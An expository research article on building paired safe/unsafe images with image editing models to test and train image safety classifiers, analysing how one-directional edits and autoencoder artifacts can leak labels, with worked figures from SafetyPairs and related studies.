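# Image editing models as a source of paired safety data, and the edit traces that can leak the label

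## What paired images are for and how an edit can give away the label

An image safety classifier decides whether a picture breaks a set of written rules. Developers train and test these classifiers on labelled images, and some now make part of those images with image editing models. They take an unsafe photograph, instruct the editing model to remove whatever makes it unsafe, and keep both versions as a pair. The two images should have opposite labels and differ only in the feature that makes one of them unsafe. In practice the editing model also changes other things, some of them invisible to the eye, and a classifier may learn to recognise those changes instead of the unsafe content.

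The safety policy is the set of written rules, and a guard model is any classifier or vision-language model (a model that takes in images and text together) that people use to decide whether an image breaks them. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) applied five policies to the same 62 image pairs. The share of unsafe images ranged from 0% under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest, which forbids even a picture of a couple embracing. Whether a pair contains one safe and one unsafe image therefore depends on the policy, so the policy has to be stated.

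### What an ordinary safety dataset leaves open

Suppose a policy forbids images of armed threats, and a guard model flags a photograph of a man holding a knife towards a shopkeeper. The knife may have triggered the flag, but so may the man's hood, the dim light or the grain of a security camera. An ordinary safety dataset contrasts this photograph with unrelated safe ones, such as a beach or a birthday party, which differ from it in all of these respects. A high score on that dataset therefore doesn't show which of these features the model relies on.

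Suppose an editor replaces the knife with a rolled newspaper and leaves the man, the shopkeeper and the light unchanged. If a guard model flags the image with the knife but not the one with the newspaper, the hood and the light can't explain the difference, because both images contain them. If it flags both, something other than the knife was enough to trigger it.

Ordinary datasets can leak the label in practice. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, audited MSSBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell if a request is safe in the scene a photograph shows. In its chat portion, a rule that calls every image with a side longer than 640 pixels unsafe is right in 82.3% of cases. Of the seven commercial models they queried, only Claude Opus 5.5 clearly did better, with 88.4%. The rule works because the safe images came from COCO, a public collection of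 everyday photographs, while the unsafe ones came from the web and are larger.

Many results of this kind are reported as AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive (here, an unsafe image) above a random negative. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off between "safe" and "unsafe", so a model can rank images well and still label them badly. On 600 MSSBench pairs, Barrios and Barrios found that the small open model Qwen3.5-2B scored the unsafe scene higher in 88.0% of pairs but labelled both scenes correctly in only 40.0%.

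Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, fitted a simple linear classifier to coarse colour statistics, with no vision model involved. It separated the labels of the VLGuard benchmark at an AUROC of 0.989 and those of MMSafeAware at 1.000. On MSSBench the same check gave 0.586, which is close to chance, but image size reveals most of the labels there, so a low score on one check is little evidence that other cues are absent.

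Models do not always use a cue that is present in the data. When Barrios and Barrios padded every MSSBench chat image to the same dimensions, AUROC fell by only 0.013 and 0.006 for the two open models that ranked the scenes best, so those models had not been relying on image size.

### From rewritten reviews to edited photographs

Language researchers have faced the same problem. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. A neural network trained on the original reviews scored 79.3% on originals and 55.7% on rewritten ones. Simpler models had learned to associate "romantic" with positive reviews and "horror" with negative ones. The workers had no reason to change such words, so each word now appeared under both labels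 and stopped predicting either. After training on both versions, the network scored about 82% on originals and 92% on rewrites.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) used the method to test models in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They made small changes by hand to test items from ten datasets, usually to flip the correct answer, and called each group of variants a contrast set. Their strict measure, contrast consistency, is the share of sets in which a model gets every item right. A guard model that calls everything safe would score zero on a paired dataset, even though it gets 50% of the images right.

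Gardner and colleagues' contrast set for NLVR2, a dataset of sentences about photographs, varied the text and also swapped in similar but different images. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) applied label-flipping replacements of images and text to hate speech, in the Hateful Memes dataset. A caption such as "love the way you smell today" is harmless over a picture of roses and mean over a picture of a skunk. For hateful memes, annotators looked for a benign confounder, the smallest replacement of image or text that makes the meme harmless. The team also rebuilt every meme with one tool and licensed stock photographs, partly to keep differences in tools and image sources from biasing the pictures. Classifiers given only the image then reached test AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.58.

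These projects relied on people to rewrite text or find a replacement picture, and the annotators of Hateful Memes spent an average of 27 minutes on each finished meme. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) used generative models instead. A language model changed one element of an image's caption, such as the breed of the dogs pulling a sled, and a diffusion model redrew the photograph to match. The correct label, "dog sled", stayed the same. The accuracy of four standard classifiers fell by 4.2 to 8.0 percentage points, so they had been relying on details such as the breed. Safety pairs use the same kind of tool to change the label. *SafetyPairs* (Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues, 2025) does this with edits that only turn unsafe images into safe ones.

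### How an editor produces the second image

An instruction-based editor takes an image and a written instruction, such as "replace the knife with a rolled newspaper", and returns a changed image. *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026), a survey, covers editors built on generative adversarial networks, diffusion models and autoregressive models. Recent editors typically use a diffusion transformer and work in three steps.

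An autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, first turns the source image into a compact code. In Qwen-Image-Edit, this code is a grid one eighth as wide and one eighth as high as the image, with 16 numbers at each position, according to *Instruction-Based Video Editing by Repurposing an Image Editing Model* (2026). A 1024 by 1024 pixel colour image is thus reduced from about 3.1 million values to about 262,000, a twelfth as many.

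The transformer then builds a code for the new image. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) describes how this code starts as random noise and the model refines it step by step, while the instruction and the source image's code stay fixed as references. Finally, the autoencoder decodes the finished code into pixels. FLUX.1 Kontext, the editor that Helbling and colleagues used, also works on such a code, according to *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025).

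The decoder generates every pixel of the edited image, including the newspaper and the shop wall behind the man, which the instruction never mentions. Because the wall has passed through the compressed code instead of being copied from the source, it may look identical but still differ in fine detail.

### When the edit predicts the label

An off-target change is any change that the instruction neither asked for nor implied. An edit trace is any property, visible or not, that distinguishes edited images from unedited ones. Either one damages a dataset only if it is also a label leak, a property that predicts the label in that dataset but has no bearing on it. *Protecting Publicly Available Data With Machine Learning Shortcuts* (Müller, Burgert and colleagues, 2023) writes this condition as P(L|F) ≠ P(L), meaning that knowing the irrelevant feature F changes the probability of the label L.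 In one well-known image collection, for example, every photograph of a horse carried the photographer's watermark, and a model identified horses by the watermark.

A decision rule that uses such a leak is a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, such as real use.

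Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, each with an edited safe image and an untouched unsafe photograph. Across the 2,000 images, P(safe) is 0.5, but P(safe | edited) is 1. A classifier that can only recognise editing, and calls every edited image safe, gets 100% accuracy, an AUROC of 1 and all 1,000 pairs right. Testing on 200 held-out pairs would not expose the problem, because the safe images in those pairs are also the edited ones.

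The same classifier blocks every ordinary photograph as unsafe, including holiday pictures, because none of them has gone through an editor. Its AUROC on these photographs is 0.5. It also passes any violent image that someone has run through an editor, for example to adjust the sky.

The edit recogniser's accuracy depends on the edit direction, meaning whether edits turn unsafe images safe or safe images unsafe. If 500 of the edits had run the other way, it would get 500 pairs entirely right and 500 entirely wrong, for an accuracy of 50%. Kaushik and colleagues had this protection because their workers rewrote reviews in both directions. They still worried that models would treat rewritten text differently, so they trained classifiers to tell rewritten reviews from originals. The best of them, the language model BERT, was right for 77.3% of the film reviews, against 50% for guessing. If every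 rewrite had run from negative to positive, that detector would also have predicted sentiment with 77.3% accuracy, just by detecting which reviews had been rewritten.

Off-target changes leak the label only when they are consistently related to it. If one edit brightens the scene slightly and the next darkens it, the changes add noise to the comparison within each pair, but this noise averages out over many pairs. If every edit brightens the scene, brightness leaks the label. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) formalizes this by modeling an edit as a shift of z_r in the features that determine the label and z_s in the features that merely accompany it, in a direction that depends on the label. In an ideal edit, z_s is zero.

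Even a small systematic shift can leak the label. Suppose the average brightness of photographs has a standard deviation of 20 units, and every edit adds 5. Ranking unrelated images by brightness then separates edited from unedited with an AUROC of only about 0.57 (assuming a normal distribution), but within each pair the edited image is always the brighter one. The leak is therefore strongest for anyone who compares the two members of a pair, or trains a model to do so.

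Changes that look random can also leak the label. One edit may garble the lettering on a poster and another may distort a hand. Even if no particular flaw recurs, the presence of any flaw predicts the label when only edited images have flaws and all edited images are safe. A change is harmless only if it is unrelated to the label.

### Testing, training and probing

How much a leak matters depends on how the pairs are used. The safest use is to test a guard model that has never trained on them, because it can't have learned from them that edited images are safe. The processing itself could still change the model's answers. Prabhu and colleagues checked for this by having their system reconstruct the test photographs without changing their content. ResNet-50, a standard classifier, scored 79.86% on both the originals and the reconstructions, and three other models' scores changed by at most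 0.4 points. This is good evidence for object classifiers of that period, but weaker evidence for a guard model whose own training data contained many harmless edited pictures, since that model could already associate editing with safety.

Tests on pairs also have a limit that Gardner and colleagues point out for contrast sets, which have only negative predictive power. Failure shows that a model's decision boundary is in the wrong place, but success on a few variants cannot show that the boundary is correct everywhere.

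Training on pairs is far riskier, because training reinforces the use of any feature that predicts the label. Müller and colleagues added a faint pattern, resembling the signature of a camera sensor, to training images and tied it to the class. Accuracy on clean test images fell from 93.7% to 33.7% for chest X-rays in a COVID-19 dataset, which is chance level for three classes, and from 87.2% to 40.4% for a set of everyday objects. Simulated dust specks had a similar effect on the X-rays (35.8%) but did not reduce accuracy on the objects (88.1%). Müller and colleagues observed that shortcuts have the strongest effect when the real task is hard. This is a problem for safety pairs, because their makers deliberately limit the real difference to a single small object. Gardner and colleagues kept their contrast sets out of training for a related reason: the sets might give a model new simple rules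 to exploit.

Mixing pairs with ordinary data weakens the leak but does not remove it. Adding 1,000 unedited safe photographs to the toy dataset means that unedited images are no longer all unsafe, but edited images are still all safe, so the edit recogniser still has an AUROC of 0.75.

The remaining use of paired images is to fit a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the internal features of a model whose weights are frozen. The probe computes a weighted sum of the features and compares it with a cut-off. It can serve as a guard model that takes little compute, or help researchers find out what the larger model represents. A probe has few failure modes of its own, but it will use any direction in the features that separates the labels, including one that encodes an edit trace. A good score on one dataset may therefore not carry over to others. Probes that Zhang and colleagues fitted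 on one safety benchmark fell to AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.67 on others.

Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, built 60 image pairs for this purpose, with edits such as turning a traffic light red. Their probe takes the average difference between the features of the safe and unsafe images and scores a held-out image by its position along that direction. Averaging over 60 pairs reduces random off-target changes by a factor of nearly eight (the square root of 60), but it does not reduce changes that all the edits share. The generative editor had altered pixels outside the intended region, so the team restored the source pixels there. The two images in each pair therefore differ only within a patch that covers a median of 2.65% of the picture. The pixels inside the patch still come from the editor, and the edited image is always the unsafe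 one.

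## How safety pairs have been built, and what the records show

Helbling and colleagues took 1,510 unsafe images and used an editor to make a safe version of each, the reverse of what Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues did. This gave them 3,020 images in total. Their paper appeared in October 2025, and a workshop on trustworthy AI at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, later accepted it. They describe each stage in enough detail for readers to trace where a label leak can enter.

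### From an unsafe photograph to a pair

The unsafe images come from LlavaGuard, a public dataset that includes a safety policy and written rationales for why images do or don't break it. The policy covers nine categories, from hate and violence to animal cruelty and disasters, and lists what an image may and must not contain. Weapons, for example, are acceptable in a legal and safe context with no sign of violence.

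GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, first captions the unsafe image. Its prompt includes the policy so that the caption covers anything that might violate the policy. The model then writes an edit instruction based on the caption, the rationale and the policy. The instruction must be one sentence of fewer than 15 words, and it may change a local object or attribute but not the perspective or composition of the scene.

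FLUX.1 Kontext carries out the instruction four times, each with a different random seed. GPT-4o also writes about five yes/no questions and the answers a successful edit should produce. Some questions cover what should have changed, such as whether a man is still holding a knife, and others cover what should have stayed the same. GPT-4o then answers them from the edited image, and the edit is rejected if any answer is wrong. None of the questions mentions safety, because the dataset is meant to test whether vision-language models can judge safety, and the team avoided relying on that judgement to build it.

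If all four edits fail, GPT-4o writes a new instruction, for up to three rounds in total, so one unsafe image can go through the editor 12 times. The authors then inspected the edits that had passed and removed those that did not match the instruction. The automatic part took about three days on four A100 GPUs.

The questions eliminated 72% of the edits, and the authors rejected 23% of the rest, so about 22 of every 100 edits passed both stages (0.28 × 0.77 = 0.216). Some unsafe images had several successful edits, so there are slightly fewer distinct pairs than edits that passed.

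### What the yes/no questions miss

The team's published prompt contains two worked examples for GPT-4o to imitate. In the first, a masked assailant with a knife corners a terrified man in an alley, and the edit replaces the knife with a baseball bat. The two questions are whether the assailant is holding a knife (no) and whether he is holding a baseball bat (yes). In the second, a child in a classroom is holding a lit cigarette, which the edit replaces with a pencil, and the questions again concern only those two objects.

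Neither example has a question about something that should stay the same, although the method calls for such questions. If the editor swapped the knife for a bat but also gave the victim a new face, dried the street and brightened the alley, both answers would still be correct and the edit would pass. In practice, some questions did cover the surroundings. Helbling and colleagues show an edit that failed the check because the editor had needlessly altered a flag. But five questions can cover only a few facts, and GPT-4o takes those facts from a caption, so the questions are unlikely to cover anything the caption leaves out.

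GPT-4o also answers the questions from the edited image alone. It can tell that a brick wall has disappeared, but not that the bricks used to be rougher or less red. Judges that see both images, and measures of how well an edit preserves pixels, can catch more of these changes. Neither the questions nor the human review detects differences too faint for people to see, such as patterns left by the editor's decoder.

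The baseball bat example has a second problem, which is that the edited image is still unsafe. A masked man cornering a terrified victim with a bat is threatening violence, and the policy forbids images of people planning or engaging in violence, yet the image would pass both questions. Human review could catch this, but the authors describe their review as a check on whether the edit matches the instruction, and this edit does. This error is a wrong label rather than a label leak, so a guard model that correctly flagged the image would be marked wrong.

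### Why the edited image is always the safe one

The team edited only unsafe images, so in all 1,510 pairs the safe image has been edited and the unsafe one has not. The toy dataset has the same pattern, and there an edit recogniser gets every pair right. Stricter filtering would not help, because it only removes individual bad edits. Every edited image that remains is still safe, so P(safe | edited) stays at 1.

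Helbling and colleagues edited unsafe images into safe ones, rather than the reverse, because this gave more realistic images. They argue that there are many ways to make a safe image unsafe, whereas most unsafe images are unsafe because of a single feature, such as blood or a weapon, and a small change to that feature is enough to make them safe. They also point out that their pipeline creates no new harmful images. These are good reasons for editing in this direction, but they have no bearing on whether the edit gives away the label.

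The choice of editor can limit the direction of editing. Piao and colleagues planned to edit in both directions, but their editor, Google's Nano Banana, does not generate explicit harmful content. They therefore only turned unsafe images into safe ones, for example by changing a weapon into a camera. Even in this direction, OpenAI's GPT-image-1 rejected some unsafe input images as too explicit, according to Lee's 2025 master's thesis, *Automatic Synthesis of Safe Counterfactuals for Harmful Images*. A dataset built with such an editor would underrepresent the most explicit material.

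The policy also affects how strongly the edit predicts the label. Piao and colleagues' strictest policy counts 59% of their images as unsafe. Only half of the images are originals, so at least 11 of the 62 edited images must be unsafe too. A classifier that called every edited image safe would get those wrong. With a single policy and a check that each edit has flipped the label, the edit predicts the label without exception.

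Outside researchers could measure how easily the edited images can be recognised if they had access to the 1,510 pairs. Helbling and colleagues write in the October 2025 version of the paper that they release the benchmark, but in the workshop abstract they write that they construct it.

### Are the edited images harder to classify?

Helbling and colleagues used their pairs to test eight vision-language models as guard models, without training them on the pairs. Each model received one image at a time with the policy and answered yes or no. The team ran the same test on 4,329 ordinary LlavaGuard images, about half of them unsafe. All eight models were less accurate on the pairs than on the ordinary images. Gemma 3 4B was the most accurate on the pairs, at 73.0%. The team describes the drop as roughly 5 points in both accuracy and F1, a score that combines precision and recall. The averages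 from their published figures are smaller, at 3.3 points for accuracy and 4.3 for F1.

The authors conclude that their images are harder to classify. Accuracy alone doesn't show which images cause the difficulty, because it combines recall (the share of unsafe images that a model flags) with the true-negative rate (the share of safe images that it passes). The paper gives recall but not the true-negative rate. When a dataset has equal numbers of safe and unsafe images, accuracy is the average of the two, so

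true-negative rate = 2 × accuracy − recall.

For QwenVL 3B, this gives 2 × 72.9 − 67.4 = 78.4% on LlavaGuard and 2 × 69.9 − 61.7 = 78.1% on the pairs. The last column of the table gives the results of the same formula for the other models. The paper does not include this calculation, but its precision figures support it. If QwenVL 3B flags 61.7% of the unsafe images and 21.9% of the safe ones, its precision should be 73.8%, which is the published value. The calculated and published precision for the other models also agree to within half a percentage point.

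| Model | Accuracy (%), LlavaGuard → pairs | Recall (%), LlavaGuard → pairs | True-negative rate (%), calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwenVL 3B | 72.9 → 69.9 | 67.4 → 61.7 | 78.4 → 78.1 |
| QwenVL 7B | 66.9 → 63.2 | 44.5 → 37.0 | 89.3 → 89.4 |
| InternVL3 8B | 67.9 → 64.3 | 46.8 → 37.1 | 89.0 → 91.5 |
| InternVL3 14B | 62.5 → 57.9 | 31.6 → 20.9 | 93.4 → 94.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 75.3 → 73.0 | 69.9 → 64.2 | 80.7 → 81.8 |
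| Gemma 3 12B | 70.9 → 67.0 | 55.3 → 47.0 | 86.5 → 87.0 |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 67.3 → 67.1 | 51.2 → 43.6 | 83.4 → 90.6 |
| GPT-4o | 68.1 → 63.1 | 46.2 → 39.2 | 90.0 → 87.0 |
| Average change (points) | −3.3 | −7.8 | +1.2 |

Recall fell for every model, by 7.8 points on average. The true-negative rate rose for six of the eight models and was almost unchanged for QwenVL 3B. Only GPT-4o passed clearly fewer of the safe images, and lower recall still accounts for 3.5 of the 5 points of accuracy it lost. The models therefore did worse on the unsafe images, which had not been edited, and on average did no worse on the edited images than on ordinary safe ones.

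The most likely explanation is selection. The comparison set contains about 2,165 unsafe examples and the pairs contain only 1,510, so at least 650 unsafe examples have no edited partner. An unsafe image ends up in a pair only if a short instruction can fix it, the editor follows that instruction, and the result passes both the questions and the reviewers' check. This favours images whose unsafe feature is small and separate from the rest of the scene, and guard models probably miss such features more often. Measuring recall on the unsafe images without a pair would test this directly.

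Editing could have an effect and still leave the true-negative rate unchanged, because two effects could cancel out. The edited images still show alleys, masks and frightened people, which should cause more false alarms than photographs of beaches. But a model that already associates an edited look with harmless pictures would raise fewer false alarms. The published figures can't separate these effects. The team also compared AUROC, which covers all possible cut-offs, and four open models again did worse on the pairs. That test can't separate the effects either, because AUROC falls if a model gives lower scores to the unsafe photographs, whether or not the edited images are difficult.

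### What the models get wrong within a pair

Pairs also let researchers see how errors on the two images are related. Helbling and colleagues found that the most common error by far was calling both images safe, followed by calling both unsafe. Getting both wrong was the rarest.

A model's true-negative rate minus its recall equals the share of pairs in which it calls both images safe minus the share in which it calls both unsafe. This difference is 16 percentage points for QwenVL 3B and 74 for InternVL3 14B. InternVL3 14B flags only 20.9% of the unsafe images, so it can't get more than 20.9% of the pairs entirely right, even though its accuracy is 57.9%. Its main weakness is a strong tendency to call images safe, which ordinary unsafe photographs would reveal just as well as pairs.

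The authors also looked for a cause in the image encoder, the part of a vision-language model that turns an image into features. They used LLaVA 1.5's encoder to measure how similar the features of the two images in each pair are, and compared this with LlavaGuard images matched to their most similar counterparts of the opposite class. The edited pairs were more similar on average, and LLaVA 1.5 made more errors on pairs with higher similarity. A model would plausibly give the same answer to two images that its encoder barely distinguishes. Highly similar pairs can still contain an edit trace, because similarity summarises all the features at once, while a linear probe can detect a small shift if it always goes in the same direction.

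### Training on pairs edited in one direction

Helbling and colleagues also tested the pairs as training data. They took between 2 and 32 images per class from LlavaGuard, made safe versions of the unsafe ones, and added these to the training set. They fitted linear probes on the features of four image encoders (CLIP, SigLIP, InternViT and DINOv2), with a separate probe for each safety category. On held-out LlavaGuard images, the probes trained with the edited images had higher F1 scores and AUROCs than probes trained on ordinary images alone.

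The held-out images had not been through the editor, so a probe couldn't gain by recognising edits. If it had learned that edited images are safe, it would have shifted all the test images towards "unsafe" to a similar degree. That shift can raise the F1 score of a probe that flags too few images, but it doesn't change the ranking of the images, and so doesn't change the AUROC. The improvement in AUROC is therefore evidence that the probes learned something about safety from the edited images.

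It is less clear that pairing was the reason. Training a probe on 16 images per class uses 32 images, and adding a safe version of each unsafe image raises the total to 48. With so little data, any additional examples may help, and the paper reports no run in which the extra 16 images are ordinary safe photographs. A second useful control would add edited versions of other unsafe photographs, so that the training set contains edits but no matching pairs. The test also included no edited unsafe images, so the experiment doesn't show how the probes classify them.

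Lee's comparison comes closer to the feared failure. In Lee's pipeline, one model captions an unsafe image, a language model rewrites the caption without the harmful content, and a diffusion model redraws the image to match the new caption. Lee trained two linear classifiers on CLIP features, each using 1,000 unsafe images from UnsafeBench, a public safety dataset. The first classifier's training set also included 1,000 ordinary safe images, while the second's included 1,000 redrawn ones. On 700 UnsafeBench test images, the first classifier was right 80.3% of the time and the second 43.6%. Two other versions of the prompts gave 42.7% and 42.6%. Most of the errors were safe images that the classifier labeled unsafe.

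A classifier that had learned to treat redrawn images as safe and all others as unsafe would make this kind of error, but there are other possible causes. Lee points out that the safe images in UnsafeBench look very different from the unsafe ones, so a classifier trained only on redrawn scenes has seen little of what ordinary safe images contain. The labels were also unreliable, because Lee did not filter the redrawn images. In a study of 50 unsafe images, four annotators gave the redrawn versions from the basic pipeline an average safety score of 0.28, on a scale from −1 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). But unsafe images labelled safe should make a classifier miss unsafe content, and the main problem here was false alarms. The other two explanations are hard to separate without running ordinary safe test images through the same diffusion model and checking whether the classifier then accepts them.

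Adding redrawn images to the ordinary training set worked better than replacing ordinary images with them. Lee enlarged the set by 10% with redrawn images and, as a control, by 10% with more ordinary images, a kind of comparison missing from Helbling and colleagues' experiment. With prompts tailored to each category, the redrawn images beat the control on public and personal health (91.6% against 88.4%), hate (88.4% against 85.4%) and deception (77.3% against 76.1%). They did worse on illegal activity (79.1% against 80.2%) and self-harm (85.4% against 86.4%). Lee reports only these five of the ten categories, chosen because redrawn images had improved accuracy or F1 there, so the benefit across all ten is probably smaller.

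The training experiment by Piao and colleagues does less to rule out a shortcut. They applied their editing procedure to the unsafe images in LlavaGuard's training set, trained a guard model on the result by reinforcement learning, and tested it on their own pairs. The model scored 49.4 overall, compared with 45.6 after training on the original LlavaGuard data and 48.7 before either training. The same editor made the safe images in both the training and the test set, so the model could have gained by recognising its edits. The largest improvement over training on the original data, from 44.1% to 54.2%, came under the policy that counts every image as safe, where a model gains by calling more images safe.

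### Why rejection rates are hard to compare

Newer editors seem to fail much less often. Mu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MinCU*, built pairs to test whether models can describe and locate a small difference between two images. The dataset does not concern safety, but it was built in a similar way. For each photograph, a language model wrote four instructions, one each for changing an attribute, an object, the number of objects and a position. Nano Banana 2, a later Google editor, produced about 13,800 edited images. An automatic check by a GPT model rejected roughly 12.5% of them for ignoring the instruction or making unintended changes. Two annotators then rated each remaining pair on a four-step scale, and about 15% of these pairs were removed because they were not rated "excellent" by both. About 74% of the edits survived both checks, compared with about 22% in Helbling and colleagues'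 work.

Better editors may explain part of this gap, but the filters also differed. Helbling and colleagues required correct answers to about five questions, and each question adds a chance of rejecting a good edit by mistake. If GPT-4o misjudged 5% of the answers, independently of one another, it would reject 23% of perfect edits (1 − 0.95⁵). The automatic check for MinCU only had to remove clear failures. The reviewers' tasks differed too. Two annotators who must both choose the top grade will reject edits that would pass a single check against the instruction.

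The source images also differed. Mu and colleagues first ranked their photographs and kept those with good quality and clear objects. Helbling and colleagues were limited to the unsafe images in LlavaGuard, and each edit had to remove the specific feature that made an image unsafe. For MinCU, the language model could pick any suitable object in the picture.

Retries also raise the failure rate, because hard images get more edits. Suppose that half of the images in a collection are easy, and two of the first four edits of each one pass, while every edit of the other half fails. Each easy image gets 4 edits, and each hard image gets 12, including retries. With 50 images of each kind, 100 of the 800 edits pass, a failure rate of 87.5%, although half of the images end up in a pair. Without retries, the failure rate would be 75%. Helbling and colleagues' 72% includes such retries, so it overstates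 how often the editor fails on a first attempt.

Rejection rates do not measure how much of an edit trace the surviving images carry. An edit can look excellent and still be easy for a classifier to recognise. MinCU gives a small example of a model learning a regularity in how its training pairs were built. The original image always came first in those pairs and the edited one second. When Mu and colleagues swapped the order in half of the test pairs, the average overlap between the predicted and correct regions fell from 72.5% to 67.6%. If the other half was unaffected, the overlap on the swapped pairs fell by about 10 points. The model could still find most of the changes, but it had learned to rely partly on the order of the images.

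### Edited or generated images under both labels

Starting from a generated image instead of a photograph can make the two images of a pair more alike in their processing. *MiSCHiEF* (Banerjee, Madi and colleagues, EACL 2026) contains 190 safety pairs and 279 pairs about culture made this way. For each safety pair, a language model wrote two captions that differ by at most three words, such as a woman plugging a lamp into an outlet and a woman plugging in a fork. OpenAI's GPT-Image generated a picture for one caption and then edited it to match the other. The authors checked every pair by hand, re-edited faulty ones once and dropped those that still had errors, but they don't report how many they dropped.

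Both images in these pairs are synthetic, so a classifier can't separate them by distinguishing photographs from generated pictures. But one of them has been through the model twice. The published editing prompt for the safety pairs inserts the safe caption, which suggests that the unsafe picture usually came first and that the safe one carries the trace of the second pass. The pairs also lack the realism of photographs, which matters if the guard model is meant for real uploads.

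Banerjee and colleagues used the pairs only for testing. Given a caption and both images, four small models chose the right image in 45% to 59% of the safety pairs, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while GPT-4o did so in 93%. Given one image and both captions, three of the small models chose the right caption 79% to 87% of the time. These three could tell the captions apart but often missed the corresponding difference in the images, which fits Helbling and colleagues' finding about similar pairs.

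*SafetyPairs* and its successors differ most in the direction of their edits. *ContraSafe-VL* (October 2026) is a dataset of 10,115 pairs made with Qwen-Image-Edit, some by adding a risk to a safe image and others by removing one from an unsafe image. Each label applies to an image and its accompanying text request together. The stated purpose of editing in both directions is to make editing artifacts less likely to become associated with one label.

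How well this works depends on how evenly the edits are split between adding and removing risks. If 80% of the edits added a risk, a classifier that called every edited image unsafe would still be right about 80% of the images. Even an equal split may leave a weaker leak, because adding a knife means painting a new object into the scene, while removing one means filling in the background behind it. A classifier that could tell these two kinds of edit apart would recover the label without recognising any dangerous objects.

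*EviSafe* (August 2026), a safety benchmark, weakens the link between editing and safety in another way. It gives each edited version of an image its own expected decision, so an edited image can keep the label of its source. A model that treated editing as a sign of safety would fail on every edited image that is still unsafe, an error that would not show up in tests on the 1,510 pairs of Helbling and colleagues.

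## Why an edit changes more than it was asked to change

Editing in only one direction does harm because edited images differ from unedited ones in more than the intended feature. An editor rebuilds every pixel from a compressed code, which alters the fine grain of the picture. It also fills in the scene according to what usually occurs together in its training images, which alters the content.

### Why the decoder redraws the whole picture

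Inpainting is the simplest case. The user marks a region and the model fills in only that region. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, write the result as

x̃ = Dec(R(Enc(x), M)),

where x is the photograph, M the marked region, Enc the encoder, R the diffusion process that rewrites the code inside M, and Dec the decoder. Even if R leaves the code outside M exactly as it was, Dec still computes every pixel of x̃. Away from the marked region, the output is therefore the result of an autoencoder round trip, which compresses an image and decodes it again with no edit made.

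Encoding an image and then decoding it produces a close likeness rather than an exact copy. *Generative modelling in latent space* (2025) explains that most of the information in an image is noise that people can't perceive. A model that works on a code without this noise can be smaller and faster. For a photograph of a dog in a field, the code can record that there is grass without recording each blade, and the decoder then draws different grass. The original and the reconstruction often look identical side by side, but flipping between them reveals the differences, especially in heavily textured areas.

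Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX models, measured autoencoders' reconstruction error on photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection. It used the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic scale on which higher means less pixel error. The autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, an early open image generator, scored 25.1 decibels, FLUX.1's scored 31.1 and FLUX.2's scored 31.5. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, these scores correspond to typical errors of about 14 steps for Stable Diffusion and 7 for both FLUX models. The company gave FLUX.1 a larger code because editing needs faithful reconstructions. Helbling and colleagues made their safety pairs with FLUX.1 Kontext, which has the same autoencoder as FLUX.1, so their safe images probably contain an error of roughly 7 steps in addition to the edit.

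Instruction-based editors change more than inpainting does, because the transformer builds a new code for the whole image. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do DiT Editors Drift?*, separate the two sources of error. Let z be the code of the source image, G(z) the code that the transformer returns after an instruction to change nothing, and Φ(z) that same code after decoding and encoding it again. Then

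Φ(z) − z = [G(z) − z] + [Φ(z) − G(z)].

The first bracket is the error from the transformer, and the second is the error from the autoencoder's round trip. The team ran ten rounds of such empty edits with FLUX.2 and Stable Diffusion 3. The transformer caused most of the drift at low spatial frequencies, which carry colour, tone and overall structure. The autoencoder had the stronger effect at higher frequencies, which carry texture and outlines. An edit can therefore leave traces at both scales.

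### How a round trip loses sensor noise

Nebioglu and colleagues derive the loss at high frequencies from a simple model of a photograph,

x = s + n,

where s is the scene and n is random noise from the camera's sensor, with an average of zero. The encoder turns x into a code z, and the decoder has only z to work from.

Many photographs that differ only in their noise share nearly the same code, and the decoder has to return the same image for all of them. If the developers trained the autoencoder to minimise squared error, the best single answer is the average of those photographs. The reconstruction is then approximately a conditional mean:

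x̃ ≈ E[x | z].

The law of total variance splits the variance of x into a part that the code accounts for and a part that it leaves open:

Var(x) = Var(E[x | z]) + E[Var(x | z)].

The first term on the right is the variance of the reconstructions. The second can't be negative, so reconstructions vary no more than photographs do. If the code captures s completely and carries no information about n, then E[x | z] = s, and the second term is the variance of the noise.

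The same argument works at each spatial frequency. A Fourier transform splits an image into patterns of different fineness. Because the transform is linear, the law of total variance applies to each of its components. Photographs and reconstructions also have the same average, so a lower variance means lower power:

S_x̃(ω) ≤ S_x(ω),

where S(ω) is the average power at frequency ω. Under the assumptions above, the missing power at each frequency is the power of the noise.

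This loss matters most at high frequencies, where the scene has little power. In natural images, power falls roughly with the square of the frequency. *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured an exponent of about 2.19 on COCO photographs. Noise that is independent from pixel to pixel has the same power at every frequency. Suppose that at some low frequency the scene has 10,000 units of power and the noise has 1. Losing the noise there reduces the total by 0.01%. At a frequency 100 times as high, an exponent of 2 leaves the scene with only 1 unit, so losing the noise halves the total.

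### Newer autoencoders and the limits of the derivation

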